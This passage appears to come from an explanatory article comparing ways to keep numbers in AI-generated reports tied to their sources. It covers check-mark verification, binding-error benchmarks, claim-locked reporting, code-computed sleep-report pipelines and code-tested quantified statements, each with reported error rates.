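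The exact-match rule, by contrast, can flag a correctly rounded number. In a demonstration with a chatbot, the database held 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69, and the renderer added a warning.

Solatorio proves that every number with a check mark matches a claim record under the policy, and that every correctly tagged number that satisfies the policy gets a mark. A number gets no mark if it has no tag, refers to a record that doesn't exist, or fails the comparison. Relaxing the policy never removes a mark. The model can't verify a number by writing a check mark next to it, because the renderer computes the status separately. These results are solid because they follow almost directly from the design, but they depend on what counts as a match.

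Suppose the claim record says that Valero is 2 miles away, and the model writes:

`The hospital is <claim id="valero_distance">2</claim> miles away.`

The identifier exists and the numbers are equal, so the renderer adds a check mark even though the sentence is false. All of the theorems still hold, because none of the four rules compares the entity in the record with the entity in the sentence. A user who opened the details of the claim could see that it was about Valero, but a driver listening to a voice assistant could not. Solatorio limits the guarantee to numbers and warns that users may take the mark to cover more. The method could therefore verify the "899" in an address but not "Ames Ct".

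The method also depends on the model tagging its numbers, and Solatorio doesn't measure how often models do so. The paper mentions only early experiments with "reasonable recall". The World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* repository provides working software but no figures on tagging either. In the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Solatorio acknowledges that models can ignore the format even when told to use it. A missing tag is safe in principle, because the number then has no mark. But if many correct numbers lack marks, users may stop paying attention to the marks.

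*ScientistOne* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a system writes research papers and tags each sentence containing a number with a line of the experiment log. A program found matching numbers for 627 of 639 claims (98.1%), and most of the failures came from the program misreading the text. However, the program accepted differences of up to 5%, so 5.9 would pass for 5.7, and it didn't check whether the matching numbers described the same thing.

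### The right number for the wrong thing

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong thing. They gave three models 540 questions about American financial filings. Code then checked whether each number in the answers matched its source (the value check) and whether it referred to the right entity, quantity, period, unit and scope (the binding check). The table gives percentages of the numbers that the code could score.

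| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the value check | 99.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Passed the binding check | 93.8 | 94.7 | 84.6 |
| Passed the value check but failed the binding check | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |

In one answer, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the Point72 group of investment managers held 256 shares in a company. That number was in a filing, but it was one firm's holding, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. On questions about such groups, about 91% of the numbers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check.

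These rates don't apply to a short record about a gas station, because the models had to find their evidence among 2,163 documents and the search often missed some of it. The binding failures also include wrong units and correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Still, these recent models copied numbers far more reliably than they matched them to the right entity.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found the same pattern in research papers written by AI agents. They labelled 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

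Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the labels of the stored value. If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* the set of words in the labels, the score is

$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose Valero is 2.4 miles away and that value is labeled "Valero distance". For "Valero is 2.4 miles away", *C* might be Valero, miles and away. The two sets share one word and contain four different words in total, so the score is 1/(√4 × √3), or 0.29. For "The hospital is 2.4 miles away", the sets share no words, so the score is 0. The checker certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and none of ten slightly different numbers scores as high.

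People agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and in the two labelled samples, 57% and 72% of the uncertified numbers were traceable to the right source. The checker is therefore useful for approving numbers but not for rejecting them. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

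### Fixing the whole statement before writing

A program doesn't have to check the entity afterwards if it fixes the entity and the value together. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called claim-locked reporting, in which code first builds a list of permitted statements. Each entry specifies the source, the numbers, the direction of an effect and how strongly the report may state it. Code prints this content, and the model writes only the connecting text. For the Valero record, code would print the name and the distance as one unit, so the model couldn't attach the 2 miles to the hospital in that statement.

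Fan and colleagues compared claim-locked reporting with a model writing freely and with a hybrid template, in which the model chose the values and code inserted them. Each method produced reports of clinical trials in which a treatment had either increased or decreased some outcome, and reviewers read 120 reports from each. Among the reports with a clear direction, the hybrid template reversed the direction in 17 of 119 (14.3%), about as often as the model writing freely, which reversed it in 14 of 117 (12.0%). Claim-locked reporting reversed it in none of 116.

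The zero is almost guaranteed, because the correct direction was in the input and code carried it into the report. The hybrid template's result is more informative, because it shows that having code insert the values is not enough if the model still chooses what they are supposed to show.

The method doesn't fully control the connecting text. For example, a model could follow the correct statement about Valero with "and the hospital is just as close". Fan and colleagues restrict such text mainly through instructions in the prompt.

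### Calculating before writing

Many reports need values that are not in the record, such as the difference between last night's sleep and a user's average. Cheng, Han and Sun, who work for the product's maker, Eight Sleep, studied a system that writes short sleep reports. In the design that Cheng, Han and Sun (2026), in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, recommend, code performs four steps before the model writes anything:

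1. It compares the night's measurements with the user's usual values.
2. It ranks the measurements and selects one to report.
3. It decides which possible causes, such as late caffeine, the user's log supports.
4. It puts the selected facts into a short hand-over for the writer.

The researchers compared this with two designs in which a single model call did all the analysis and writing. One design's prompt contained the data and the rules, and the other's added worked examples and arranged the data in tables. The researchers ran six models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 280 nights of data from 20 users.

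In another experiment, they kept the code but gave one of its four steps to a model. The table shows averages over the six models. It gives numeric errors as a percentage of the numbers in the reports, and the other errors as percentages of reports.

| Design | Numeric errors | Range across models | Wrong measurement selected | Unsupported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code does the analysis | 0.7 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
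| One call, rules only | 24.5 | 11.0–54.2 | 80.2 | 11.2 |
| One call, with examples | 23.8 | 3.4–38.9 | 68.6 | 2.0 |
| Model makes the comparisons | 16.9 | 6.6–26.7 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| Model ranks the measurements | 1.2 | 0.0–3.1 | 65.8 | 8.7 |
| Model selects the causes | 1.5 | 0.3–5.0 | 2.5 | 24.5 |
| Model writes the hand-over | 4.8 | 1.5–8.1 | 1.2 | 10.7 |

Most of the numeric errors seem to come from the comparisons. In one example, a user slept 5 hours 47 minutes against an average of 6 hours 56 minutes, and the report gave the difference as 1 hour 38 minutes instead of 1 hour 9 minutes.

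More surprisingly, the error rate rose from 0.7% to 4.8% at the hand-over, even though code had already done all the calculations and the model only had to pass on the facts. A model may change the facts each time it rewrites them, so it makes sense to have code prepare the final input too.

However, the study judged correctness by agreement with the company's own pipeline. It counted a measurement as wrong if the pipeline's selection rule wouldn't have chosen it, so the code that applies the rule naturally scores 0.0%. The test for numeric errors is less circular, since 1 hour 38 minutes is simply the wrong difference. But its reference facts also came from the pipeline, so a model that averaged over a different number of nights might count as wrong. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether the reports were medically sound or users found them helpful.

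They also state that their design cost less than both single-call designs, but their detailed results support this only for the prompt without examples. With examples, a single call was slightly cheaper for all six models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it cost $0.0189 per night, compared with $0.0218 for their design.

### Running code to test a conclusion

Code can also test statements such as "Most of these places are less than 5 miles away", which a search for individual values can't verify. If *R* is the set of places and *S* the set of things less than 5 miles away, the usual definition of "most" is

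$$\text{most}(R,S)\iff |R\cap S|>\tfrac12|R|$$

If five of eight places are less than 5 miles away, the statement is true, because five is more than four. A program can check this by counting the rows and comparing the numbers. It can also check "Valero is closer than the hospital" by testing whether 2 miles is less than 5 miles.

Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had language models write the tests. They created 100 artificial tables with 15 rows each and asked four open models for 20 statements per table, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most". Each model then wrote a Python function to test each of its statements. The models received the column names but not the values, so they couldn't tailor the tests to the data. Running the functions on the tables gave accuracies from 48.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 93.8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

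People also checked the statements for 30 tables per model:

| Model | True according to the code (%) | True according to people (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 56.3 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3 | 75.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.0 | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.3 | 96.5 | 97.5 |

Overall agreement was 91.2%. The code rejected a true statement in 172 of the 211 disagreements and accepted a false one in the other 39. Some functions treated "most" as "all", so three distant places out of eight would have made them reject the statement about distances. Others rejected "X or Y" when only one of the two was true.

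Python will count the rows correctly, but it will count the wrong thing if the model misunderstood the statement. If the same model writes both the statement and its test, one misunderstanding can affect both. A developer who needs only a few kinds of conclusion could write and check the tests once instead of having a model write a new one each time. The figures also leave out the 5 to 22 tables out of 100 for which a model failed to produce usable statements or code.

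### Rigid text, maintenance and wrong data

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, tested an extreme case of leaving work to code, in which language models wrote a complete rule-based generator in Python that then ran without any model. Experts read 100 of its outputs on WebNLG and found no hallucinations, whereas 5% of the outputs from a prompted Llama 3.3 contained unsupported facts. The experts found language problems in 19% of the rule-based texts and 22% of Llama's, although the traditional objection to leaving more work to code is that the text becomes stiff.

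An automatic judge gave the rules less favourable ratings. On other factual records, it rated 73% of the rule-based texts as grammatical, compared with 98% of Llama's. On records with swapped names, the figures were 52% and 82%. The stiffness therefore seems to depend on how closely new records resemble those the rules were written for. Leaving the wording to a model should reduce this problem, though inserted values can still clash with the surrounding grammar.

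Rules also need maintenance. Some of Lango and Dušek's generators crashed when dates had a different format. Two software engineers corrected omissions in the generated code, in almost all cases within five minutes, but someone first has to notice the error. A new domain needs more work, since developers using claim-locked reporting have to define the kinds of statements, the list of entities and the restrictions on wording. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a compromise for clinical-trial reports, in which a language model interprets varied table labels and code checks the numbers. The rules still have to be extended to cover merged cells and definitions in footnotes.

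The checking code can also be wrong. While developing NumTrace, Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in their scoring program. Fixing them raised Claude's pass rate on the binding check from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers hadn't changed. Because code repeats the same mistake every time, the mistake is easier to find and fix, but until then it affects every record of that kind.

Code takes little compute to run. Lango and Dušek's generator processed the WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama 3.3 took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card.

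None of these designs can correct errors in the source data. If the database has the wrong distance for Valero, SymGen will insert it, and Proof-Carrying Numbers will put a check mark beside it. The mark means only that the number matches the database, but a driver could easily take it to mean the distance is right.
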